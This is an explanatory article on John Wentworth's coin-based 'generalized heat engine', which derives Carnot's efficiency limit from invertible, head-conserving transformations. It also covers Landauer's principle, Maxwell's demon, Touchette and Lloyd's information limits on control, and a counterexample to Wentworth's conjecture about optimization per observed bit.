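# Wentworth's generalized heat engine: a coin model of how much work can be extracted from uncertain resources

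## Stating a problem as a heat engine made of coins

The generalized heat engine is a toy model in which two collections of biased coins stand in for the hot and cold bodies that drive an engine. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of artificial agents, set it out in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Generalized Heat Engine* was posted on 5 November 2020 and *Generalized Heat Engine II* the following day, according to GreaterWrong (2020), a mirror of the forum. Wentworth uses only rules about coins to derive the limit that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, places on every heat engine.

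A physical heat engine takes in heat from something hot and uses some of that energy to do work, such as pushing a piston. Power plants are an everyday example (Jaramillo, 2021). By Kelvin's version of the second law of thermodynamics, no engine can turn all of its heat into work, because some of the energy must go into heating something cool (Oregon State University, *Heat Engines Handout*). *Generalized Stat Mech* (Lorell, 2024), a follow-up to Wentworth's posts, describes a simple engine in which a pipe joins a tank of hot water to a tank of cold water. A piston in a small box along the pipe moves as heat passes from the hot tank to the cold one.

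Wentworth wanted versions of "work", "heat" and "temperature" that apply where there are no atoms and no energy. Much of this was easy because statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the statistics of very many particles, is largely information theory, which already applies to any subject. The principle of maximum entropy, explained below, supplies a general notion of temperature. Wentworth still lacked an equally general account of why an engine needs two temperatures and can't draw work from a single uniformly warm body.

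### Bits, entropy and the most uncertain distribution

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so recording the toss of a fair coin takes one bit. A coin that usually lands tails takes less on average, because a good record spends few symbols on the common outcome. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2. Toss it twice and write 0 for two tails, 10 for a head then a tail, 110 for a tail then a head, and 111 for two heads. Two tails come up 64% of the time, and the record averages 1.56 bits a pair, or 0.78 bits a toss (own calculation). Longer blocks bring the average down towards a floor. That floor is the coin's entropy, and for a coin with heads-probability p it equals

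H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The formula gives 0.72 bits for this coin, which Wentworth calls "hot", and 0.47 bits for a "cold" coin with a 0.1 probability of heads. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random variable, and it measures the uncertainty of someone who has not yet seen that outcome. The entropies of independent coins add, so n hot coins have a total entropy of 0.72n bits.

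Claude Shannon published this measure in 1948, in a paper on communication. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts how Edwin Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student in statistical mechanics. Jaynes later showed that Shannon's entropy and the entropy of the physicists Boltzmann and Gibbs follow from the same logic, and in 1957 he introduced the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, a person with partial knowledge should adopt the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts, since any other would assume information the person does not have. Shannon was more cautious, and in a short 1956 piece he advised moderation in applying information theory to other fields.

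Without any constraint, the most uncertain distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Five coins then have 32 equally likely configurations, or 5 bits of entropy. If someone learns that exactly one coin shows heads, only five configurations remain and the maximum entropy drops to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

Wentworth treats each pool of coins as a maximum-entropy distribution of this kind, with the number of heads as the constraint. Independent coins fix that number only on average, not exactly. Wentworth's later *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that the same difference hardly matters in physics for a system with many roughly independent parts, whose total energy stays very close to its average. The same holds for the coins. In a thousand hot coins, the number of heads typically strays from 200 by about 13, and fixing it at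 exactly 200 lowers the entropy only from 722 bits to 717 (own calculation).

### The rules, in the order a user would fix them

Wentworth starts with two pools, one hot and one cold, each with a large number n of independent coins. The hot coins are written XH1, XH2, ... and the cold coins XC1, XC2, ..., with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Wentworth chose a probability of heads below one half for both pools so that an extra head raises the maximum entropy of either pool, as extra energy usually does for a physical body.

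Next, the user names the conserved quantity. Here it is the total number of heads across both pools, which plays the role of energy. Heads can move from one pool to the other as long as the total stays the same.

The user next specifies which transformations are allowed. A transformation is a rule that gives some of the coins new values computed from the old ones. The user must fix the rule before anyone looks at the coins. The rule must keep the total number of heads the same, and it must be invertible, meaning that anyone who knows the rule and the final configuration can work out the initial one.

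Some very simple rules fail. Turning over a single coin is invertible but changes the number of heads. Sorting two coins so that a lone head always ends up in front keeps the number of heads but isn't invertible, because head-tail and tail-head both end up as head-tail. The rules that pass only shuffle configurations that have the same number of heads. For three coins, only 36 of the 40,320 invertible rules conserve heads (own calculation).

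Last, the user decides what counts as work. Wentworth defines it as the number of coins, w, chosen in advance, that the transformation makes heads with near certainty, meaning the remaining doubt vanishes as the pools grow. A pool of a thousand hot coins holds about 200 heads, but none of them counts as work because nobody knows in advance which coins they are. In the second post, Wentworth tightens the definition slightly by adding coins outside both pools, all known to start as tails. Work then means turning those coins into heads, which makes it easier to distinguish the movement of heads from the movement of uncertainty.

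Wentworth illustrates an allowed transformation with three coins. The first cold coin controls the third and seventh hot coins, which swap places if the cold coin shows 0 and stay put if it shows 1. With a prime for the new values:

XC1′ = XC1

XH3′ = XC1 · XH3 + (1 − XC1) · XH7

XH7′ = XC1 · XH7 + (1 − XC1) · XH3

The right-hand sides of the three lines add up to XC1 + XH3 + XH7 whatever the cold coin shows, so the rule conserves the number of heads. The rule is also invertible. The cold coin doesn't change, so it still shows whether a swap took place, and applying the rule again undoes the swap. Of the eight configurations of these three coins, the rule exchanges (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) and leaves the other six unchanged.

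Computer scientists already knew this rule as the Fredkin gate. In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) built a model of computation from components that are invertible and conserve the number of 1s, and showed that such components suffice for universal computation. Wentworth's two constraints therefore don't limit how complex a calculation the machine can carry out, provided it has some spare coins in known states.

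As an engine the swap is useless. Both hot coins have the same odds, so exchanging them leaves every probability exactly where it was.

### The designer's viewpoint

The ban on looking at the coins reflects the position of someone designing a machine. The designer of a refrigerator decides how it will work before it runs, and cannot measure where the atoms around it will be. Because the laws governing those atoms are reversible, the number of states they might be in can shrink only through an observation, which the designer cannot make. Likewise, an invertible rule in the coin model sends each initial configuration to a different final configuration with the same probability, so the entropy of all the coins together stays the same.

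The designer can influence where the uncertainty ends up. A refrigerator, for example, leaves its designer more certain about the inside of the box and less certain about the bodies that power it.

Four coins are enough to see this happen (own calculation). Let A, B and C be hot coins and D a cold one. The rule swaps two configurations and leaves the other fourteen alone. If B and C are the only heads, it makes A and D the only heads, and vice versa. Both configurations have two heads, and applying the rule twice undoes it, so it is allowed. B and C are the only heads with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0288, and A and D with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0128, so the rule moves heads from B and C to A and D more than twice as often as it moves them back. The chance of heads rises from 0.2 to 0.216 for A and from 0.1 to 0.116 for D, and falls from 0.2 to 0.184 for B and C.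 B and C become more predictable, with their entropy falling from 0.72 to 0.69 bits each, while A and D become less predictable. The joint entropy of the four coins stays at 2.63 bits.

This simple rule already resembles an engine. In the more common direction, two heads leave the hot coins B and C. One goes to A, which the designer might have picked as the coin to fill, and the other goes to the cold coin. A chance of 0.216 is far too low to count as work, which requires near certainty. Achieving that takes large pools and a much more complicated rule.

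The machine can still observe things while it runs. In Wentworth's swap, it reads the cold coin, and what it does to the hot coins depends on the result. But the machine is part of the system, so its observations must be invertible and conserve the number of heads, like every other transformation. The designer is also uncertain about the machine's record of an observation, as well as about what was observed.

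Other arguments, such as those about Maxwell's demon, justify the claim that observation cannot lower the total entropy by counting the observer's memory as part of the system. Wentworth preferred the designer's viewpoint because it is simple and carries over easily to other subjects, including the design of AI systems that operate inside their environment. *Generalized Stat Mech* instead defines the microstate as the full list of which coins show heads, and the macrostate as the number of heads in each pool, for example 200 in the hot pool, 100 in the cold pool and 0 among the work coins. Lorell assumes that the macrostate at one moment determines the macrostate at the next, which rules out any step whose visible result depends on the hidden arrangement of the coins.

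| Coin model | Physical heat engine |
|---|---|
| Which coins show heads | Microstate: the exact state of every particle |
| Number of heads | Energy |
| Hot pool (heads-probability 0.2) | Hot bath |
| Cold pool (heads-probability 0.1) | Cold bath |
| Heads in unknown places within a pool | Heat |
| Chosen coins that are heads with near certainty | Work |
| Allowed transformation | Running the machine under reversible laws that conserve energy |
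| Price of a head: the bits of maximum entropy a pool gains with one more head | Inverse of temperature |

In the last row, a pool's share of heads determines its temperature but is not equal to it. As the share rises towards one half, each additional head adds less entropy, so the pool counts as hotter.

### Why the transformations must be invertible

Conservation of heads is easy to accept, since it means the resource is scarce. Invertibility seems more like a rule carried over from physics. A commenter on the first post asked what the requirement "buys us" and wondered whether it was there only to make the engine an ideal example.

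If a transformation could merge configurations, the user could apply the forbidden sorting rule to the entire hot pool and put its heads at the front. Nearly 0.2n coins would then be heads with near certainty, with no cold pool and no waste (own calculation). Almost all the heat would become work, so there would be no limit to derive. Conservation serves a different purpose. *Generalized Stat Mech* proves the second law using reversibility, without mentioning any conserved quantity, but Lorell adds conservation before building the engine because heads might otherwise pile up among the work coins on their own.

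Wentworth replied in the comments that, on a current understanding, reversibility at the level of microstates is crucial for getting anything that resembles classical thermodynamics, including the second law and the efficiency limit. Similar reasoning would still work without it, but would need extra steps to separate operations that reduce the number of possible microstates from those that only move uncertainty around, and the result would have a different character. Wentworth therefore kept the assumption as a test. If the coins reproduce known thermodynamics, the set-up is probably right, and it makes sense to generalize from there. Wentworth does not argue that problems outside physics are invertible, and concedes in the second post that many are not.

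Another commenter answered the question by pointing to the Carnot cycle, the idealized engine of thermodynamics courses, which physicists also call reversible, but in a different sense. A Carnot engine is reversible as a whole machine, with no friction or leaks, and nobody can build one. Wentworth's condition applies at the microscopic level, where, as Fredkin and Toffoli put it, "distinct initial states always lead to distinct final states". Physicists take this to be true of the atoms in any engine, even a rusty, badly insulated one.

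## Computing how much work the pools can yield

### Why one pool yields nothing

Suppose the designer has only the hot pool and wants to make w of its n coins heads with near certainty. The transformation is invertible, so the final configuration must determine the initial one. A coin sure to be heads carries no information, so the other n − w coins must hold all of the pool's initial 0.72n bits. Wentworth points out that extracting work is therefore a problem of data compression.

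If compression were the only requirement, a good code could pack the 0.72n bits of entropy into about 0.72n coins and leave the other 0.28n free to take a known value. Builders of quantum computers have considered this method for preparing bits that start out partly random. *Algorithmic Cooling and Scalable NMR Quantum Computers* uses the limit from Shannon's theory that lossless compression of n bits, each with entropy H, can leave at most n(1 − H) of them in a known state.

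The plan fails because the number of heads must be conserved. Fully compressed data look like tosses of a fair coin, since any bias towards heads or tails would allow further compression. The 0.72n compressed coins would therefore include about 0.36n heads. Even if all the spare coins were tails, that would be more than the 0.2n heads in the pool.

Compressing the data only partly doesn't help either. Wentworth argues that the pool already has as much entropy as its number of heads allows. Requiring w particular coins to be heads leaves fewer possible configurations, so the maximum entropy drops and the original information no longer fits.

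Wentworth calls this proof "hand-wavy", but a shorter one is exact and works for a pool of any size (own calculation). In a hot pool of n coins, every configuration with k heads has the same probability, 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k). An allowed transformation only shuffles configurations with the same number of heads, so each configuration's probability stays the same. The designer therefore can't change any coin's probability of heads from 0.2.

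An equally strict limit applies to physical systems. In *On the Computational Power of Molecular Heat Engines*, Janzing notes that reversible operations on quantum systems extract no energy from any number of copies of a system in thermal equilibrium. Janzing also proves a converse, that enough copies of a system will yield energy if the system is not in equilibrium and has some chance of being above its lowest energy.

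### What two finite pools yield

Each pool on its own is as uncertain as its number of heads allows, but the two together are not. They contain 0.3n heads among 2n coins, an average share of 0.15. If every coin landed heads with probability 0.15, the total entropy would be 1.220n bits, but the actual total is 1.191n bits. The engine can use the difference of about 0.029n bits (own calculation).

Full compression is still impossible, since it would need about 0.6n heads. Wentworth therefore asks how far partial compression can go. After the transformation, w coins are certain to be heads. The other 2n − w coins share the remaining 0.3n − w heads, and they hold the most information when each has the same chance of being one of them. Setting their entropy equal to the amount they must hold gives

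(2n − w) · H((0.3n − w) / (2n − w)) = 1.19n.

Wentworth's solution is w = 0.011n, which is 3.7% of all the heads, or 5.5% of those in the hot pool. Unrounded entropies give about 0.0104n, or 3.5% of all the heads (own calculation). With a thousand coins in each pool, the two pools contain 300 heads in total and yield about ten as work.

The post first gave different figures because minus signs were missing throughout. Wentworth found the error after a reader noticed that the post described coins biased towards tails but analysed them as if they were biased towards heads.

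The equation sets an upper limit on w, and with large enough pools the designer can get as close to it as desired (own calculation). Nearly all the probability lies on roughly 2^(1.19n) starting configurations. If w is slightly below the limit, more than enough final configurations have all the chosen coins heads up. The designer can therefore assign each likely starting configuration its own final one with the same total number of heads. The designer assigns the unlikely ones to the remaining final configurations, so the work is nearly certain but not guaranteed.

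*A Resource Theory for Work and Heat* (Sparaciari, Oppenheim and Fritz, 2016) proves a corresponding theorem for quantum systems. Reversible operations that conserve energy can turn many copies of one state into copies of another, with accuracy that improves as the number of copies grows, if and only if the two states have the same entropy and average energy. The conversion needs some auxiliary systems, but their number grows more slowly than the number of copies, so their contribution per copy approaches zero. Wentworth similarly says that the compression may need one or two extra coins to handle unlikely cases.

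Very small pools yield no work. Janzing shows that no reversible operation extracts energy from one hot and one cold two-level system with equal energy gaps, because their higher-energy joint states are already less likely. One hot and one cold coin behave the same way. The probability is 0.72 that neither shows heads, 0.18 that only the hot coin does, 0.08 that only the cold coin does, and 0.02 that both do.

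The smallest set of coins that does not follow this ordering has three hot coins and two cold ones (own calculation). The chance that all three hot coins are heads and both cold coins are tails is 0.00648, and the chance of the reverse is 0.00512. A machine that exchanges these two configurations, passing the extra head to or from an outside store, gains a head slightly more often than it loses one. Its average gain is 0.0014 heads, which falls far short of work in Wentworth's sense.

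### The price of a head

The 3.7% yield differs from an engine's efficiency as physicists normally define it. Their efficiency is the work the engine gets from each further unit of heat when the hot and cold bodies are too large for their temperatures to change noticeably. Wentworth's second post calculates the equivalent for the coins by assigning each head a value in bits.

A pool of n coins with K heads has a maximum entropy of about nH(K/n). Adding one head raises it by the derivative of this expression with respect to K, which is

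log₂((1 − p) / p), where p = K/n.

Allowing one more head raises the maximum entropy of the hot pool by log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and that of the cold pool by log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. In optimization, such a number is called a Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which the best attainable value improves when a constraint loosens by one unit. Here the multiplier corresponds to the inverse of temperature in physics, so the hot pool has temperature T_H = 1/2 and the cold pool has temperature T_C = 1/3.17, or about 0.315.

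The second post also changes the accounting by using outside coins for work. In the first post, the work coins came out of the pools, which left the pools with fewer coins to hold information. In the second, each pool keeps all its coins and gives up only heads. The outside coins hold no information at the start or the end, because their states are known at both times.

Wentworth then treats the engine as arbitrage, like a trader who buys where a good is cheap and sells where it is dear:

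1. Moving one head from the hot pool to the cold pool lowers the hot pool's maximum entropy by 2 bits and raises the cold pool's by 3.17. The total rises by 1.17 bits.
2. Moving one head from the hot pool to an outside coin lowers the total by 2 bits, since the outside coin ends up certain.
3. The total must not fall, or the original information would no longer fit. Each head of work therefore needs 2/1.17, or about 1.71, heads moved from hot to cold.

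For each head of work, 2.71 heads leave the hot pool. The efficiency is 1/2.71, or 37%. With temperatures in place of numbers, the engine must move 1/(T_H/T_C − 1) heads to the cold pool for each head of work, and the efficiency becomes

1 / (1 + 1/(T_H/T_C − 1)) = 1 − T_C/T_H.

This is Carnot's formula for the best possible heat engine. Johal and Jayannavar (2019) explain in *The many avatars of Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* that the formula depends only on the ratio of the two temperatures, not on what the engine is made of.

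The efficiency matches Carnot's formula exactly only when the work coins come from outside the pools. Under the first post's rules, they come from the pools, and each one takes away some of its pool's storage space. The loss is smallest for a cold coin, about 0.15 bits, but even if the designer uses only cold coins for work, the efficiency is 35% instead of 37% (own calculation).

Those outside coins must still end up as heads with near certainty. If they could end up uncertain, they would absorb entropy as a cold pool does, and the apparent efficiency would rise. The physicists Ito and Hayashi (2016) guard against the same loophole in *Optimal performance of generalized heat engines with finite-size baths* by requiring that the battery storing the work not also act as a "cold reservoir".

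These bit requirements also explain how badly a single pool fails under the new accounting. Turning one outside coin into heads using the hot pool alone requires 2 bits, and there is no second pool from which to recover them, so the chance of success is at most about 2⁻², or one in four (own calculation). For ten outside coins at once, it is about one in a million.

Wentworth notes that a system may have several conserved quantities, each with its own counterpart to temperature. Ito and Hayashi prove a Carnot bound for physical baths that exchange several such quantities, for example energy and particles. The bound on extracting one quantity includes a term for each of the others, so an engine can waste less heat if it also lets particles flow in the right direction.

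### What happens as the pools run down

The 37% applies only to the first few heads. As heads leave the hot pool they become scarcer there, so the entropy change per head rises in that pool, while in the cold pool it falls. The gap between the two narrows until they are equal and the engine stops. The table follows the best possible engine from start to finish, with work going into outside coins (own calculation).

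| Heads taken from the hot pool | Share of heads, hot pool | Share of heads, cold pool | Work so far | Average efficiency | Efficiency of the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | – | 37% |
| 0.010n | 0.190 | 0.107 | 0.0034n | 34% | 32% |
| 0.030n | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.0087n | 29% | 20% |
| 0.056n | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.0113n | 20% | 0% |

The total yield of 0.0113n is slightly higher than the 0.0104n under the first post's rules, because the pools keep all their coins. Sparaciari and colleagues derive the same kind of maximum for physical systems. Their battery starts in its lowest-energy state, as Wentworth's outside coins start as tails, and the maximum work is the energy the system can lose while its entropy stays the same. For a pair of one hot and one cold coin, their formula also gives 0.0113 heads (own calculation).

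When an engine brings two equal bodies to a common temperature, its average efficiency is typically about half its initial efficiency. Johal and Jayannavar describe the textbook case, in which each body needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The overall efficiency is then 1 − √(T_C/T_H), which would be 20.6% at the coins' starting temperatures. Johal and Rai (2014), in *Near-equilibrium universality and bounds on efficiency in quasi-static regime*, derive a formula for any two identical bodies that start at slightly different temperatures. The average is 2η/(4 − η), where η is the Carnot efficiency, or 20.3% for the coins. The exact calculation for the coins gives 20.4%, even though their temperatures are not especially close.

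A designer who wants to stay near 37% must therefore draw only a little from large pools. Ito and Hayashi show that finite baths always fall short of the Carnot bound. To leading order, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the heat drawn divided by the size of the baths. For the coins, taking Q heads from the hot pool yields about 0.37Q − 2.4Q²/n heads of work when Q is much smaller than n (own calculation). With a thousand coins in each pool, ten hot heads yield about 3.4 heads of work on this estimate, compared with 3.7 from inexhaustible pools.

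Real engines face a further loss that the coin model leaves out because it does not include time. Johal and Jayannavar point out that an engine reaching the Carnot limit would need infeasibly long cycles, so its power output would vanish. The coin model's limit applies however long the transformation takes.

### Checking the limit by counting

*Generalized Stat Mech* derives the same limit without probabilities. Lorell fixes the number of heads in each pool and counts the arrangements that fit. The count can never fall, because the coins evolve invertibly and the numbers of heads at one moment determine the numbers at the next. If it fell, two starting arrangements would have to end as the same one. The work pool adds nothing to the count, since its heads fill known places in a known order.

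When fewer than half of the hot pool's coins are heads, no work can be extracted from that pool alone, because moving a head to the work pool leaves fewer ways to arrange the remaining heads. With a hundred coins and 20 heads, the number of arrangements drops to about a quarter (own calculation), consistent with a loss of 2 bits.

For two pools, Lorell imagines a machine with a dial that sets how many heads pass from the hot pool to the cold pool before one goes to the work pool. A lower setting sends a larger share of the heads to the work pool, but the machine stops if the setting is too low, so the best setting is the lowest at which it still runs.

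A small case can be worked out by hand (own calculation). Let each pool have a hundred coins, with 20 heads in the hot pool and 10 in the cold. One head goes to work and m heads go from hot to cold. The new number of arrangements divided by the old is

[C(100, 19 − m) · C(100, 10 + m)] / [C(100, 20) · C(100, 10)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b coins out of a. The ratio is 0.25 for m = 0, 0.47 for m = 1, 0.75 for m = 2 and 1.03 for m = 3. Two moves leave too few arrangements and three leave just enough. Four heads therefore leave the hot pool for each head of work, an efficiency of 25%.

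The count also shows that a suitable rule exists. With three moves there are about 3% more final arrangements than starting ones, so the designer can assign a different final arrangement to each starting one. All these arrangements have the same total number of heads, so the rule is an allowed transformation.

Part of the gap between 25% and 37% arises because the pools are small, so each head moved noticeably changes how much the next one affects the number of arrangements. The rest comes from rounding m up to a whole number. Lorell defines m as the first integer that leaves enough arrangements. Very large pools need 1.71 moves, so m is 2 and the efficiency would be 33%. Lorell's estimate of 1.7 treats m as continuous and comes from a plot for a thousand coins per pool, made after the online calculator Wolfram Alpha timed out on the exact solution.

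A fractional m makes sense if the machine handles heads in batches. When the pools are large enough for the entropy change per head to stay fixed in each, extracting ten heads of work takes 18 moves, an efficiency of 36%, and extracting a hundred takes 171, an efficiency of 36.9% (own calculation).

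## Accounting for observation and erasure

The 37% limit assumes that the designer fixes the transformation before anyone looks at the coins. Someone who could look would pick the heads out of the hot pool and line them up as work, without needing a cold pool. Physicists have long argued about whether the same could be done with molecules. Their usual answer is that looking need not require work, but erasing the memory of what was seen does.

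### Maxwell's demon and Landauer's principle

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called a demon, at a door between two rooms of gas at the same temperature. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One room warms and the other cools, so an engine could run on the temperature difference, which the second law forbids.

Leo Szilard's 1929 version of Maxwell's demon needs only one molecule. In each cycle, the demon slides a partition into the middle of a box, sees which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side. As the one-molecule gas expands, it takes in heat from its surroundings and does kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature.

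Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, names von Neumann, Gabor and Brillouin among those who thought that every measurement must dissipate about kT of energy, enough to cancel the demon's gain. Bennett disagrees, because copying a bit onto a blank register is invertible, unlike erasing a bit's only copy. Anyone holding both copies can subtract one from the other to recover the blank.

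The idea that erasure uses energy comes from Landauer's 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. Landauer imagined a particle in one of two wells, ZERO on the left and ONE on the right, and looked for a single procedure that leaves it in ONE wherever it started. Someone who knows the particle is in ZERO can push it over the barrier and brake it on the way down, recovering all the energy, and someone who knows it is in ONE needs to do nothing. But without friction, no single push works for both cases. If such a push were run backwards, it would send a particle at rest in ONE to two different places, and the laws of mechanics allow only one path from each starting point. The coin rules forbid merging configurations for the same reason.

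Landauer counted states to find the minimum heat that erasure must release. A bit that could be ZERO or ONE has twice as many physical states open to it as a bit known to be ONE, so resetting it lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must take up at least kT ln 2 of heat for each erased bit, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. This minimum equals what Szilard's demon gained by its observation. Landauer did not guarantee that any device could reach it.

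The figure applies to random data. Landauer noted that if the bits are all known to be ZERO, a procedure built for that case can turn them into ONE without increasing entropy. Bennett points out that using an all-purpose erasure procedure on known data is a mistake, because it still heats the surroundings but can't reduce the data's entropy, which is already zero. He also notes that the entropy can go into disordering something else in the environment instead of leaving as heat.

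*Landauer's Principle* (2016) describes the result as "somewhat disputed". The philosophers John Earman and John Norton devised a demon that follows one of two routines, depending on where it finds the molecule. Each routine returns the memory from a known state to its starting state, so neither appears to erase anything. Bennett replies that both routines lead back to the same first instruction, after which nothing in the memory shows which one ran. This merging is an erasure and requires as much work as any other.

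Earman and Norton also pose a dilemma. If the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the principle can't prevent a violation. Bennett concedes that this has "some justice" and defends the principle as an explanation of where in the cycle the demon must expend work. The dilemma is only a weak objection to the coin model, because the memory there consists of coins under the same rules as all the others. The limit on erasure therefore follows from invertibility and needs no separate assumption.

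Wentworth did not derive that work requirement in *Generalized Heat Engine* or its sequel. Lorell discusses observation in *Generalized Stat Mech*, under the heading "The Big Loophole". A Geiger counter and a roulette wheel both break Lorell's rule that each macrostate determines the next. The counter's clicks, for example, depend on the hidden state of single atoms. Lorell presents Landauer's principle as a repair that replaces this rule with the weaker assumption that the number of possible macrostates can't grow.

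Lorell objects that this sometimes fails too. When crystals form in a solution, each has an orientation that an observer can measure, but that variable didn't exist before the crystals formed. Lorell leaves open which version of the second law holds in practice. An engine that runs in cycles would have to dissolve its crystals before starting again, so the objection seems to matter more for one-off events than for engines.

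### A demon among the coins

The coin rules imply a version of Landauer's principle (own calculation, as is the rest of this subsection). Each bit can be stored in a pair of outside coins, with head-tail for 0 and tail-head for 1. Both states contain one head, so storing a 0 takes as many heads as storing a 1.

A pair that is equally likely to be in either of two states holds one bit of entropy. To reset it to head-tail, an invertible transformation has to move that bit somewhere else, but both pools are already as uncertain as their number of heads allows. Adding one head lets the hot pool hold 2 more bits, or the cold pool 3.17 more. Erasing one bit therefore takes 0.5 heads of work at the hot pool, or 0.315 at the cold pool. A head can't be divided, but erasing a hundred bits together takes about 50 heads at the hot pool, or 32 at the cold one. As in Landauer's formula, the work required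 is proportional to the temperature.

The trade also works in reverse. A pair in a known state can absorb one bit of uncertainty from the hot pool, so that up to 0.5 heads can be extracted from the pool as work.

A demon that starts with a blank memory and makes the best use of each bit it observes gains 0.5 heads per bit. Clearing its memory at the hot pool uses up all 0.5 heads, leaving no net gain. Clearing it at the cold pool uses up only 0.315, so the demon keeps 0.185, or 37% of what it gained. It then works as an ordinary heat engine, with its memory carrying entropy from the hot pool to the cold one.

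A demon that only collects heads does worse. Suppose it looks at a thousand coins in a much larger hot pool and exchanges every head it finds for an outside tail. To look at each coin, it can use a controlled swap like the one in Wentworth's example, with the hot coin determining whether the two coins of a memory pair change places. The demon collects about 200 heads, and its records compress to 722 bits. Clearing them takes 361 heads at the hot pool or 228 at the cold pool, and both are more than it collected.

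The demon has overlooked the thousand coins now known to be tails. They can absorb uncertainty from the rest of the hot pool, which frees another 161 heads for work. That brings the total to 361, and the demon breaks even at the hot pool. With the cold pool, it keeps 133 heads, again 37%.

### How much entropy an observation can remove

A thermostat or an autopilot does the same kind of thing as the demon, measuring a system and acting on the result. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), made that comparison and proved a limit for controllers of every kind. Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the controller's action, and Y the state that results. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), and it satisfies

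ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

The last term is the mutual information between state and action, or how many bits one reveals about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X|A), where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the action is known. This term is zero for a blind policy, which chooses its action independently of X, whereas a sighted policy lets the action depend on X. ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution.

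If every action changes the environment invertibly, the proof takes one line:

H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) = H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A).

The inequality holds because knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Y. The first equality holds because, for a fixed action, an invertible change preserves entropy. Rearranging gives ΔH ≤ I(X;A), since a blind policy can't reduce entropy in such an environment and the blind term is therefore zero. Wentworth's designer is in the same situation, except that the theorem doesn't count the controller's memory. The demon that looked at a thousand hot coins used 722 bits of information to remove 722 bits of entropy from them, the most the theorem allows.

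The general proof is only slightly longer. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd treat a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Each blind controller takes a single fixed action on a starting distribution already narrowed by the observation, so it removes at most ΔH_blind of entropy.

Their simplest example is a single random bit that the controller can leave alone or flip. A controller that observes the bit and flips every 1 always ends with 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the observation provides 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy (own calculation).

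A controller can also fail to use information it has measured. Touchette and Lloyd analyse one that measures a position with random error and then moves the system back by the whole reading. When the error is as large as the spread of positions, this leaves the position as uncertain as before, because the measurement error replaces the original spread. Moving the system back by half the reading removes half a bit of uncertainty, which is all the information in the measurement (own calculation from their formulas).

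Some environments add uncertainty whatever the controller does. In a chaotic system, small differences in position grow at every step, so the blind term can be negative. Even the action that adds the least entropy then adds some at each step, and Touchette and Lloyd showed that the controller has to gather at least that many bits per step to stop the entropy from rising.

### A guessing game with five bits

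*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, applies it to a guessing game. A computer draws a string of five bits at random, and the player submits another. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

A player who sees none of the bits can lower the entropy only slightly. Always submitting 11111 makes the output 00000 in two cases out of 32 instead of one, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and guess ones for the rest, which lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. The entropy falls to 4.63 bits with two bits visible, 2.83 with four, and zero with all five.

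The last bit alone therefore removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the contribution of each additional bit. The first four bits helped the player very little because a nearly right guess earns nothing in this game.

The blind term here is 1 bit. A blind player achieves this reduction by submitting 11111 when the computer draws only 00000 or 11111 with equal odds, which makes the output certain. For the player who sees four bits, the entropy falls by 2.17 bits, so an observer who knows only the input and output distributions can infer at least 1.17 bits of mutual information, while the true figure is 4 bits. If the observer tests the same player on strings that all end in 1, the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, and the observer can infer at least 3 bits.

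*Proof Explained* shows that the inequality fails when both kinds of policy are compared on the same starting distribution. In its modified game, a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer draws one of two strings with equal odds. A player who sees which string it drew removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by 2.48 bits (own calculation), so one observed bit makes a difference of 3.48 bits. Touchette and Lloyd avoid the problem by taking the best blind result over all starting distributions, which is zero in this game.

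### A password worth a million bits

In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit lets a system perform at most one more bit of optimization. In this setup, the system receives a randomly chosen goal, observes part of the environment, and acts. Wentworth measured optimization as the number of bits someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone when the system uses the best available strategy. This measure is different from the fall in entropy.

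In Wentworth's small example, the outcome is 0 if a system's action matches a random bit and 1 if it doesn't. If the system can't observe the bit, the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. Observing the bit lets it guarantee either outcome, so one bit of observation provides one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

The conjecture is false, and Wentworth accepted a counterexample. In it, a channel can carry a million bits but requires a random 50-bit password. The action consists of a guess at the password and a message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A system that doesn't see the password guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A system that sees the password gets all million bits through. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimization, far more than the conjecture's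 limit of 50.

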